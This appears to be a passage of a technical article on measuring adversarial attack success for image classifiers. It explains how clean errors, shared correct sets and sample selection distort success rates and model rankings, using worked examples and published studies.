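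Other results in the benchmark fit this explanation. The 27 attacks that Wang, Ge and colleagues class as gradient-based range from 7.5% to 68.4% on ViT, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on AT, as if the AT figures had a floor. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote, shows a similar floor at about 26%. In targeted attacks, a clean error counts as a success only if it happens to match the label the attacker chose, so clean errors should contribute almost nothing. Every targeted attack scores 0.3% or less on AT except OPS, which scores 45.2%. These targeted results are weaker evidence than they seem, since some targeted attacks also transfer badly to undefended models.

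None of this proves what AT's clean error is. Its accuracy on the 1,000 unaltered images would, but Wang, Ge and colleagues don't report it. They also don't specify which version of the model they used, and *Fast is better than free* describes ImageNet training for two perturbation limits, 2/255 and 4/255. An earlier transfer study, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), attacked the released 4/255 version and described that limit as the most common setting on ImageNet.

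A clean error near 39% is plausible, given the results for comparable models. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports 60.2% clean accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports 60.6% for another adversarially trained ResNet-50. But these are different models, and a set of 1,000 selected images may be easier or harder than the images their developers tested them on.

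Suppose AT's clean error is 39% and w = 1. Then a = 0.61, and the conditional success rate of I-FGSM is (0.397 − 0.39)/0.61, or about 1%. For OPS it is (0.609 − 0.39)/0.61, or about 36%. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumed values.

| Assumed clean error of AT | I-FGSM, conditional rate | OPS, conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 51.1% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 44.1% |
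| 35% | 7.2% | 39.8% |
| 39% | 1.1% | 35.9% |

The estimate for the weak attack, I-FGSM, is much more sensitive than the estimate for the stronger one to a number that the benchmark doesn't contain. Depending on that number, I-FGSM breaks either two in five of AT's correct answers or hardly any.

An attack called ADA scores 38.4% on AT, which is the lowest figure for any untargeted attack and is below the assumed clean error of 39%. Either the clean error is no higher than 38.4%, or ADA corrected some of AT's mistakes and w is below 1. If the clean error is 39%, ADA must have corrected at least six of the 390 initially misclassified images, which is quite possible for a transfer attack.

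The effect of the missing figure depends on how people use the benchmark. Its main purpose is to compare attacks, and all attacks on a given target face the same clean errors. If w is also about the same for each attack, a higher published rate means a higher conditional rate, so the ranking is correct. The difference of 21.2 points between OPS and I-FGSM is then also meaningful: OPS broke correct answers on about 212 more images. But the ratio between two attacks' conditional rates depends on the clean error. OPS appears to be about one and a half times as effective as I-FGSM on AT, but with a clean error of 39% it would be about thirty times as effective.

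Comparisons between targets are much less reliable. If its clean error is near 39%, the adversarially trained classifier may be harder to fool than an ordinary ViT, even though the I-FGSM results make it look easier.

Publishing clean accuracy would remove most of the doubt. *BlackboxBench* (2023), another comparison of attacks, lists the clean accuracy of all its models, including the adversarially trained ones. It measures accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An exact conversion, though, requires clean accuracy measured on the same images as the success rate. If a study attacks only a subset of the test images, accuracy on the full set only estimates *a*.

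*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which tests transfer attacks on an ImageNet-compatible set of the same size, also calculates its "fooling rate" over all the adversarial examples. *SAIPAS*, the radar study, uses the same term for the conditional success rate. The difference hardly affects the radar study because its classifiers are between 98.8% and 99.7% accurate. For Model Q, the fooling rate would be 30% if conditional and 58% over all inputs.

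Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, survey twenty attacks that work without access to the target model's internals. They argue that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers worked under matching conditions. Those conditions should include how each paper treats inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack. Among the surveyed attacks, Square Attack tries to move the prediction away from the true label, so it has nothing to do on such an input. CornerSearch tries to change the model's original prediction to any other, so it may correct the mistake.

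### How leaderboards count clean errors

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so a mistake on a clean image lowers a model's score by the same amount as a mistake caused by an attack. In the example, Model P would rank above Model Q.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) describes how AutoAttack computes robust accuracy. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and passes only the images that survive each attack to the next. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Images that the model misclassifies from the start need no attack, since nothing could make them count as correct, so w = 1 by construction.

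Lorenz and colleagues report a success rate over all samples and say that it carries the same information as robust accuracy. That is true if clean errors count as successes, because the rate is then one minus robust accuracy, but not if the rate is aq, the share of all inputs that the attack newly broke. Their results rule out aq. Their undefended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 87%, so an attack could newly break at most about 87% of the images, but they report 100% for AutoAttack. They must have either counted the clean errors as successes or left those images out.

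### How average distances count clean errors

Clean errors also affect the average distance that an attacker must move an input, which is the measure used in the checklist experiments. For images, Carlini and colleagues define this distance using the clean input's true label as the reference. An input that the model already mislabels needs no change, so it counts as a zero in the average.

The average over all inputs is then a times the average over the initially correct ones. Suppose breaking a correct answer takes a mean change of 4/255 for Model P and 6/255 for Model Q. Over all inputs, the averages are 3.8/255 for P and 3.6/255 for Q, so the ranking reverses, as it did before. For a targeted attack, Carlini and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest input that receives the attacker's chosen label, so a clean error scores zero only if the model already gives that label.

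If a model misclassifies more than half of its clean inputs, its median distance is zero, however hard its correct answers are to break. The five-layer network in 92nd place on RobustBench would have a median of zero. Model Q misclassifies 40% of its clean inputs, so its median depends only on its most fragile correct answers. Only one sixth of its correct answers need a smaller change than the median.

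The same curve shows both distances and success rates. Robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is greater than ε. If an evaluator plots robust accuracy against ε, the curve starts at the clean accuracy, and the area under it equals the average minimum distance.

### What Carlini and colleagues advise reporting

Carlini and colleagues say that failing to report clean accuracy can invalidate a claim of robustness. They explain that if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, users may be unwilling to give up any clean accuracy for robustness.

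If an attacker alters a share p of the inputs, chosen without regard to whether the model gets them right, the model is correct on a(1 − pq) of all inputs, again with w = 1. Compare Model P with a third model that has a clean accuracy of 80% and a conditional success rate of 25%. The third model has higher robust accuracy, 60% against 47.5%, but P gives more correct answers overall unless the attacker alters more than about 55% of the inputs. If the attacker alters 10% of the inputs, P is right 90% of the time and the third model 78%.

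They also ask for a curve of attack success against perturbation size, extended until the attack succeeds on every input. The curve shows how clean errors were counted. A conditional rate or a prediction-change rate starts at zero, whereas original-label success over all inputs starts at the clean error, which is 5% for Model P and 40% for Model Q. A curve of newly broken inputs as a share of all inputs also starts at zero, but it cannot rise above the clean accuracy. For Model Q it would level off at 60% and so appear to fail the check that a large enough perturbation always succeeds.

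Carlini and colleagues say that evaluators who use several attacks should combine them per input, counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each break 300 of Model P's 950 correct answers, and 125 of those answers are broken by both. Each attack alone has a conditional success rate of 32%, but together they break 475 answers, or 50%. An evaluator can also treat leaving the input unchanged as an attack. Every clean error then counts as a success, and w is 1 even if all the other attacks are transfer attacks.

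For a transfer attack scored without that addition, clean accuracy alone doesn't determine the conditional rate. A paper would also have to state how many of the inputs the target initially got wrong it got right after the attack. Evaluators who have run the target on both the clean and the altered images can count these without running it again.

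## Choosing samples that all models classify correctly

Clean errors can distort a success rate only if the evaluator attacks inputs that the model already gets wrong, so many researchers leave those inputs out. In studies of several models, they often keep only the shared correct set, the samples that every model classifies correctly before the attack.

### The procedure

The evaluator runs every model on the clean test set and drops each sample that at least one model gets wrong. The evaluator then draws a subset of the remaining samples, attacks every sample in it, and divides the number of misclassified samples by the size of the subset.

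Let C_m be the set of clean samples that model m classifies correctly. The shared correct set for M models is the intersection C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_M. If D is the subset drawn from it, the success rate against a target t is the fraction of samples in D with h_t(x') ≠ y, where h_t(x') is the target's label for the attacked sample and y is the test-set label.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced the transfer attack MI-FGSM, used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images that all seven of the classifiers it studied classified correctly. Inception-v4 misclassified 48.8% of the images that MI-FGSM altered using a different network, Inception-v3, and 22.8% of those that the older I-FGSM altered using the same network. Because Inception-v4 had classified all 1,000 originals correctly, MI-FGSM caused 488 new errors and I-FGSM caused 228.

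The size of the subset limits how precise the rate can be. For a rate near 50%, the margin of sampling error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 1.4 points with 5,000.

The evaluator also has to prepare images the same way for the clean and attacked runs. Many classifiers resize and crop a picture before labelling it, which can change the label. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested a group of classifiers on one set of attacked images, with and without each model's usual preparation, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. Average accuracy was 87.79% with it and 86.16% without it. If an evaluator prepares the clean and attacked images differently, some errors caused by cropping may count as attack successes.

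### Why researchers filter this way

In an early example, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues selected 100 ImageNet images that all five of their models classified correctly. They explained that testing transfer between two models is "less meaningful" if the models cannot classify the original image. The MI-FGSM paper gave almost the same reason a year later. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) repeated that reason for 5,000 images and the same seven networks as the MI-FGSM paper. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025), which used 1,000 images and four of those networks, replaced "less meaningful" with "meaningless".

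The filter's most obvious benefit is that errors on clean images can't count as successes. Every model has a clean accuracy of 100% on the shared correct set, so a = 1 and the formula for original-label success, aq + (1 − a)w, reduces to q, the conditional success rate. The evaluator no longer needs to know w, the share of clean errors that survive the attack, and clean errors no longer set a minimum for the measured success rate. In the MI-FGSM paper, I-FGSM scored 4.1% against one of the defended classifiers, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues, who didn't filter, reported 39.7% for I-FGSM against their adversarially trained target. Both studies let the attacker move each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, but the defended models were different, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

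The evaluator also tests all models on the same images, and so can compare two models image by image and count how many images fool both, only the first, or only the second.

The filter ensures initial correctness, so prediction-change success and original-label success are the same. The attack libraries that gave three different rates for one small example would all report the same rate on a shared correct set. It also makes no difference whether the software builds the perturbation from the surrogate's own prediction or from the supplied label. But the filter doesn't ensure truth proximity, so error-region success can still differ from the other two.

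### Which models have to be right

Some studies filter samples separately for each model. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks two models that operate computer screens. Each model receives a screenshot and an instruction and gives the coordinates of a click, which is correct if it lands on the intended button or field. Before the attack, OS-Atlas got 1,071 of 1,272 tasks right and UGround got 1,123. The paper attacks each model only on the tasks that model got right, and reports success rates of 75.07% for OS-Atlas and 72.93% for UGround.

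Readers can calculate the other measures from the reported size of each model's set of correctly classified samples. The clean accuracies are 84.2% and 88.3%, and the robust accuracies under this attack are about 21% and 24%. The two success rates are harder to compare because they are measured on partly different samples.

In a transfer attack, some software returns an input unaltered if the surrogate already misclassifies it. The target's prediction then stays the same, and the evaluator records a failed attack even though there was no perturbation to transfer. Requiring both models to classify the original input correctly excludes such cases. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) applied this rule to 200 ImageNet images.

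Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) describe the same rule for models that classify rows of a table in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. They trained four target models and a surrogate neural network for each of three datasets, which cover hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmission quality. Keeping only the samples that the target and surrogate models classified correctly left 85%, 69% and 91% of the respective test sets.

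They then drew equal numbers from each class, which gave attack sets of 182, 1,000 and 1,000 samples. The set of 182 came from a test set of about 1,240 Twitter users, so most of the samples that passed the filter went unused, presumably because one class was rare. A balanced draw gives the rare class more weight than it has in the test set. If that class is easier or harder to attack, the success rate will differ from the rate over all the samples that passed the filter.

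Itzhakev and colleagues also report a "transfer success rate", which filters the samples again after the attack by including only those that fooled the surrogate. In one test on the intensive-care data, 87.8% of the attacked samples fooled the surrogate and 45.4% of those also fooled the target, so the success rate over all attacked samples was 39.9%. A reader who compares the 45.4% with another paper's rate over all attacked samples would overrate the attack.

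Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use only samples that every surrogate and target in a comparison gets right. Most of their evaluations use 500 such samples. They apply the rule to image classifiers and to systems that answer questions about pictures, where every system must answer the question correctly.

Some of the tested defences clean up an image using a partly random process before classifying it. They may classify a clean image correctly once and misclassify it the next time, so a few of the errors seen under attack might have happened without it. An evaluator can estimate how many by running the defence on the clean images a second time.

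A large perturbation may also damage an image so much that many models misclassify it, without exploiting any weakness they share. The shared correct set does not exclude these failures, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues deal with them separately by reducing the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 4/255. Among attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50, the highest average success rate on other undefended models fell from 71.9% to 14.3%.

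Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had a similar concern about random changes to an image but used a stricter filter. They kept 496 images that five classifiers all labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. They wanted images far from the boundaries between classes, where random noise is unlikely to change the predicted label.

The drawback of this threshold is that it removes the correct answers that are easiest to break. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on pictures that had been displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again. Among images that a classifier had originally labelled correctly, the least confident fifth contained on average 58% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 36% of those on mild print photographs.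 An attacker would probably also find low-confidence answers easier to change, although these failures did not come from deliberate attacks.

Every selection rule that involves several models makes the sample depend on the list of models. If a later study adds a model, it has to remove the images that the new model gets wrong, so the earlier success rates come from a different set of images. The benchmark by Li and colleagues has 5,000 images that all its target models classify correctly. It reports the targets' accuracy on the attacked images instead of a success rate, so that others can add models more easily.

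For the original targets, this accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. For a model added later, it also reflects any errors the model makes on the 5,000 clean images. Reporting accuracy avoids calling those errors "attack success", but the new model's figure is still not quite comparable with the old ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues keep the sample fixed by using the same 1,000 images for every target, but their success rates include images that the target misclassifies without an attack.

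### How large the set can be

The clean accuracies of the models set limits on the size of the shared correct set. Model m misclassifies a share 1 − a_m of the test set. A sample drops out if at least one model gets it wrong, so the most samples drop out when no two models make a mistake on the same one. The lost share is then the sum of all the error rates. The fewest drop out when the errors of the weakest model include everyone else's, and the lost share is then the weakest model's error rate alone. The share of the test set that remains therefore satisfies

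max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − a_m)) ≤ share kept ≤ the lowest a_m.

If the models' errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistake on a sample doesn't change the probability that another model misclassifies it, the expected share is the product a₁ × a₂ × … × a_M. The table shows how quickly these figures diverge as models are added.

| Models | Accuracy of each | Smallest possible share | Share if errors are independent | Largest possible share |
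|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 10.7% | 80% |

For two models, the limits are often narrow enough to be useful. The two models in *MissClick* must have had between 922 (1,071 + 1,123 − 1,272) and 1,071 correct tasks in common. Ran and Zhao could therefore have compared the models on the tasks both got right and kept at least 72% of the test set.

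Wei and colleagues apply the two-model version of these limits to a single model's correct answers before and after a perturbation. The model's robust accuracy is the share of samples it classifies correctly both times, so a reader who knows only the clean accuracy and the accuracy under a transfer attack can still put limits on it. If the two accuracies are 80% and 60%, robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%.

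The limits can also help to check how a study chose its samples. On the video data of Itzhakev and colleagues, the four targets have accuracies of 98% or 99%, and the surrogate has 96%. One target and the surrogate could therefore misclassify at most about 6% of the samples between them, but the filter removed 9%. Filtering by a single pair of models can't explain that loss unless the reported figures contain an error. All five models together could misclassify up to 11%, so the study seems to have kept only the samples that all five classified correctly. The share of attacked samples that fooled the surrogate is also consistent with this, because it is the same for all four targets, as it would be if they shared one attack set.

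Assuming that all five models had to be right, the next table compares the reported shares with the limits.

| Dataset | Smallest possible | If independent | Reported | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 57% | 64% | 85% | 88% |
| Intensive care | 0% | 30% | 69% | 77% |
| Video transmission | 89% | 89% | 91% | 96% |

All three reported shares are larger than they would be if the models' errors were independent, and two are close to the maximum, so the models must often have misclassified the same samples.

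### Images that are easy or hard for every model

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured this overlap on a much larger scale. They trained variants of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, usually changing only one thing at a time, such as the learning rate, the order of the training images or the architecture. They compared thirteen of these networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The networks' accuracies ranged from 65.87% to 71.47%, averaging 69.05%.

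Thirteen independent networks with that average accuracy would all be right on about 0.8% of the images (0.6905¹³), or roughly 400 out of 50,000. The actual networks were all right on 48.2%, or about 24,100 images. The limits alone would have allowed anything from 0% to 65.87%.

| Outcome | Share if errors are independent | Share observed |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen networks right | 0.8% | 48.2% |
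| Some right, some wrong | 99.2% | 37.5% |
| All thirteen networks wrong | less than 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Meding and colleagues call the images that every network classifies correctly "trivial" and those that every network misclassifies "impossible". Errors in the test labels explain only a small part of the impossible group.

Because of this overlap, even thirteen mediocre classifiers leave plenty of images to attack. But their shared correct set would consist entirely of trivial images and exclude the 37.5% on which the networks differ. It would also leave out about 30% of the images that the average network classifies correctly.

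To describe the overlap between two models, Meding and colleagues use a score called error consistency, written κ (kappa). It compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance. As *LAION-C* (2025) explains, two models agree on a sample if both are right or both are wrong, and they disagree if only one is right. Let o be the observed share of samples on which they agree. The share expected by chance is e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and the score is

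κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same samples. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) acknowledges that the name is imprecise, because the score also counts samples that both models get right. It keeps the name because accurate models agree on most samples, so their few errors provide most of the evidence about whether they work alike.

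For two models with the same accuracy a, these formulas imply that the shared correct set is a² + κa(1 − a) of the test set. This share is a² when κ = 0, as for independent models, and reaches its maximum of a when κ = 1. The ResNet-18 variants had κ scores of about 0.7, so two networks with 69% accuracy would both classify about 63% of the images correctly, compared with 48% if they were independent. Scores for pairs don't determine how many images three or more models all classify correctly, so an evaluator still has to count those images.

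Meding and colleagues repeated the comparison with very different models to check whether such high agreement depended on the networks being similar. The eleven models included a vision transformer, an adversarially trained network and CLIP, which was trained on images together with text. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. The 46.0% includes images that one model got wrong, so the set that all eleven classify correctly would be somewhat smaller.

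The models may agree because they have learned nearly the same rule, or because the test set contains many images that are easy or hard for almost any model. To find out which, Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images and recalculated the scores. Error consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero, which suggests that the models do differ and that the easy and hard images had hidden the differences.

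Removing those images is bound to lower the scores somewhat. With only two models, only images they disagree on would remain. Meding and colleagues reply that any pair from a larger group can still agree on the remaining images. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the selection itself.

Shared errors also appear outside ImageNet. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) studied classifiers of skin images and found 823 images that every model got wrong. To estimate how many to expect by chance, the study randomly reassigned the models' errors to images 100,000 times, which usually produced between zero and three such images.

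Meding and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a neural network. The volunteers chose correctly about 81% of the time. In a second experiment, eight people described 100 images from each group. The models' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main subject and 37% on images without one. It was 61% on images that showed objects in a normal way and 34% on images that showed them very oddly. A shared correct set drawn from ImageNet therefore probably over-represents images that have a clear main subject and show it in a normal way.

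## How the shared correct set changes success rates and rankings

Images that every model in a study classifies correctly are usually harder to attack than images that only some of the models get right. Attack success rates therefore tend to be lower on the shared correct set than on each model's own correct set. The drop differs from model to model, so using the shared set can also change which of two models looks more robust.

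### Why shared images tend to resist attack

A classifier in effect divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. To make the classifier mislabel an image it classifies correctly, an attacker has to push the image across a boundary, and a more distant boundary takes a larger perturbation to reach.

Two classifiers trained on the same photographs have similar but not identical decision boundaries. If an image lies just inside the correct region for one model, the other may misclassify it. Both models are more likely to classify an image correctly if it lies deep inside that region. An evaluator who keeps only the images that both models classify correctly therefore discards more images near a boundary than far from one, and each additional model removes more of the images near a boundary.

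Limiting the evaluation to images that every model classifies correctly makes the set harder to attack only to the extent that models find the same images difficult, as Meding and colleagues showed they do on ImageNet. A model that made its mistakes on random images would shrink the set without making it harder to attack.

### Three models and a thousand images

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Model 1 classifies 900 of them correctly, Model 2 classifies 600 correctly, and 580 images are in both correct sets. An evaluator then attacks each model on every image that model classified correctly.

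| Images | Number | Attack breaks Model 1 on | Attack breaks Model 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 580 | 116 (20%) | 145 (25%) |
| Only Model 1 right | 320 | 192 (60%) | – |
| Only Model 2 right | 20 | – | 12 (60%) |
| Both models wrong | 80 | – | – |

The conditional success rate is 34.2% (308/900) for Model 1 and 26.2% (157/600) for Model 2, which makes Model 2 look more robust. On the shared set, the rate is 20% for Model 1 and 25% for Model 2, which makes Model 1 look more robust. Model 1 also has the higher robust accuracy, since it classifies 592 images (59.2%) correctly under attack and Model 2 classifies 443 (44.3%).

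The conditional rate is a weighted average. If s is the share of a model's correct answers that fall in the shared set, then

conditional rate = s × (rate on shared images) + (1 − s) × (rate on its other correct images).

The value of s is 64% for Model 1 and 97% for Model 2. The attack breaks 60% of the other images for both models. Model 1 does at least as well as Model 2 on each kind of image but still has the higher conditional rate, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This happens because more than a third of Model 1's correct answers are on images that Model 2 gets wrong, and those answers are easy to break.

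The shared set removes this disadvantage, but it also leaves out correct predictions by Model 1. Under attack, Model 1 still gets 128 of those 320 images right, whereas Model 2 had all 320 wrong before the attack began. Unlike the shared-set rate, robust accuracy counts those 128 images.

Now suppose the evaluator adds a Model 3, which is right on only 300 of the 580 shared images. On those 300, the attack makes Model 1 wrong on 45 and Model 2 wrong on 42.

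| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional success rate | 34.2% | 26.2% | Model 2 |
| Success rate on images that Models 1 and 2 get right | 20% | 25% | Model 1 |
| Success rate on images that all three get right | 15% | 14% | Model 2 |
| Robust accuracy | 59.2% | 44.3% | Model 1 |

Both shared-set rates fell, as expected if the remaining images are harder to attack, but Model 2's fell further. On the 280 images removed by adding Model 3, the attack had broken 71 of Model 1's answers (25%) and 103 of Model 2's (37%). Model 1's lead came entirely from those images, so it disappeared when they were removed, although neither model had changed. Model 2 is now ahead by three images in 300, which is too small a gap to establish that it is better.

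In published studies, the sample also depends on which models are tested. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) draws a new set of 5,000 ImageNet images for each experiment from those that all the models in that experiment classify correctly, so experiments with different models use different images. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, use 100 images that all 48 of their models classify correctly. One of these models is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose accuracy they describe as low, so the other 47 are tested only on images that it also classifies correctly.

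The shared correct set can change even when the names of the models stay the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, now supplies newly trained versions of its ResNet networks, and they recommend using them. In a study that follows this advice, "ResNet-50" will classify different images correctly than it did in an older paper.

### Easy and hard images within one shared set

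In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) measured how much images still differ after passing the filter. They used seven ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. All seven correctly classified 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images (38%). Ozbulak and colleagues call working with these images a "best-case analysis", since the filter removes any image that is hard for even one model.

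They attacked every image on each of the seven models, using PGD, MI-FGSM and CW. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. PGD and MI-FGSM could change each pixel by up to 38/255, more than twice the 16/255 limit common in transfer studies. After each step of an attack, they checked whether the perturbed image also fooled any of the other six models, and they saved the version with the smallest perturbation. This favours the attacker, who could not check the target at every step in a real transfer attack.

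Each of the seven surrogates has six targets, so an image can transfer up to 42 times per attack. The study produced 825,005 successful transfers in total. Of all possible transfers, 22% succeeded for PGD, 14% for CW and 67% for MI-FGSM. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

Ozbulak and colleagues then tested the images without an attack. They added random noise to each image, or shifted all its pixel values by the same amount, within the same limit of 38/255. For 9,615 images, about half the set, at least one of the seven models' predictions changed. They called these images fragile and the other 9,410 hard. Attacks transferred much more often from the fragile half, although both halves came from the same test set and had passed the same filter.

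The models' confidence in their original predictions also helps identify images whose adversarial versions transfer often, and it takes less computation to check. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability that a classifier assigned to a label by the highest. A ratio near 1 means that another label was almost as probable as the predicted one. The correlation between this ratio and the number of transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Images with a high ratio also needed smaller perturbations. Both results fit the idea that these images lie closer to a decision boundary.

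The link is easier to see in the transfer rates. The table gives PGD's average rate on the 10% of images with the lowest ratios, on all 19,025 images, and on the 10% with the highest ratios.

| Surrogate and target | Most clear-cut tenth | All shared images | Least clear-cut tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
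| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

An evaluator using only images that all seven models get right could report that PGD almost never transfers from ViT-L to AlexNet, or that it nearly always does, depending on which of those images they chose. Petrov and Hospedales kept only images from five classes on which all five of their classifiers had a confidence of at least 0.98, so their images were probably like those in the most clear-cut tenth. Low transfer rates on such a set would be weak evidence about transfer on ordinary photographs.

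Two rows of the table suggest that the ranking of models can depend on difficulty, as it did in the invented example. When the surrogate is DenseNet-121, VGG-16 is easier to fool than ResNet-50 on the whole set (33.6% to 29.4%) but harder to fool in the most clear-cut tenth (5.4% to 7.4%). The same reversal occurs with CW but not with MI-FGSM. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences are small and the two tenths may not contain the same images.

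### How much random draws differ

Most researchers attack only a subset of the 19,025 images, and Ozbulak and colleagues found that 1,000 was the most common subset size in published work. They therefore drew 1,000 images at random from the shared set, recorded the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that the lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

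That figure matches the results for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the rate averaged 44.7% but ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. Three other model pairs in the supplement have slightly wider ranges for PGD, the widest being 13.6 points for AlexNet to SqueezeNet. The perturbation size needed, measured as the largest change to any pixel, also varied by up to 8/255 between draws.

A range of 12.5 points is about what chance alone should produce. If 44.7% of the images in the shared set transfer, the rate in a random draw of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Across 10,000 draws, the highest and lowest rates should each lie nearly four standard deviations from the average, or about 12 points apart. The rates of two research groups that each draw 1,000 images once should usually differ by much less. The difference should be less than about 4 points in 19 cases out of 20, or less than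 2 points if each group draws 5,000 images.

Ozbulak and colleagues also tried to make the results more stable by removing the quarter of the images with the lowest probability ratios and the quarter with the highest. The range for ViT-B to ViT-L fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points, which is more than trimming should cause. Each image either transfers or does not, so the spread between random draws depends almost entirely on the average rate and the number of images. The average had fallen only to 42.0%, so chance should still have produced a range of about 11 points. For ViT-L to ViT-B, the same trimming reduced the range only from 12.3 to 10.1 points, which is close to the range expected by chance.

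Trimming may therefore stabilize results less than readers might expect from the headline figure. It also replaces one selected set with another, which changes the average rate. An evaluator who wants a more stable rate can attack more images instead.

### Sampling noise and selection bias

All of these draws come from the shared set, so they show how far a rate on 1,000 shared images may differ from the rate on all 19,025. They can't show how far the rate on the 19,025 differs from the rate on all the images that a model (or both a surrogate and its target) classifies correctly. Drawing more shared images reduces the first error but doesn't change the second.

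In the three-model example, the second error equals the share of correct answers outside the shared set (1 − s) multiplied by the difference between the success rates outside and inside that set. The error is 14.2 points for Model 1 but only 1.2 points for Model 2.

Without attacking the excluded images, an evaluator can only set limits on this error, because the attack might fail on all of them or succeed on all of them. Suppose ViT-B and ViT-L both get the same 75% of the ImageNet validation images right. The shared set then contains about half of the images in that 75%, because the other five models also had to be right. If the PGD transfer rate is 44.7% inside the set, it could be anywhere from 23% to 72% over all the images that the two transformers get right. The true figure is probably above 44.7%, since the excluded images tend to be easier to attack, but the evaluator can't tell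 from these data how far above.

A researcher could measure the bias directly by grouping one model's correct answers by how many other models were also right, then comparing attack success rates across the groups. No published study seems to do this for deliberate attacks. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) come closest in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all classified correctly. They then attacked these with PGD, moving each pixel by at most 1% of the full range, and kept the 15,554 that all three models still classified correctly.

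On a comparison set of non-robust images, the same attack reduced the accuracy of all seven models to 0%. On the selected images, the three models used to select them had accuracies between 87% and 100% under attack, and the other four had accuracies between 41% and 58%. Images chosen because some models handle them well are thus harder to attack on other models too.

Pestana and colleagues applied two filters, however, and their results do not separate the effects. The three models agreed on 43% of the photographs, and only 3.6% of those survived the attack. The second filter was much stricter, so it presumably accounts for most of the difference.

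In the same figures, PGD made at least one of the three models err on over 96% of the photographs that all three had classified correctly. If a white-box attack on undefended models succeeds nearly every time, excluding the difficult images can hardly lower its success rate, so the shared correct set probably matters least there. The bias can be larger when the rate is well below 100%, as it often is for transfer attacks, small perturbations and defended models.

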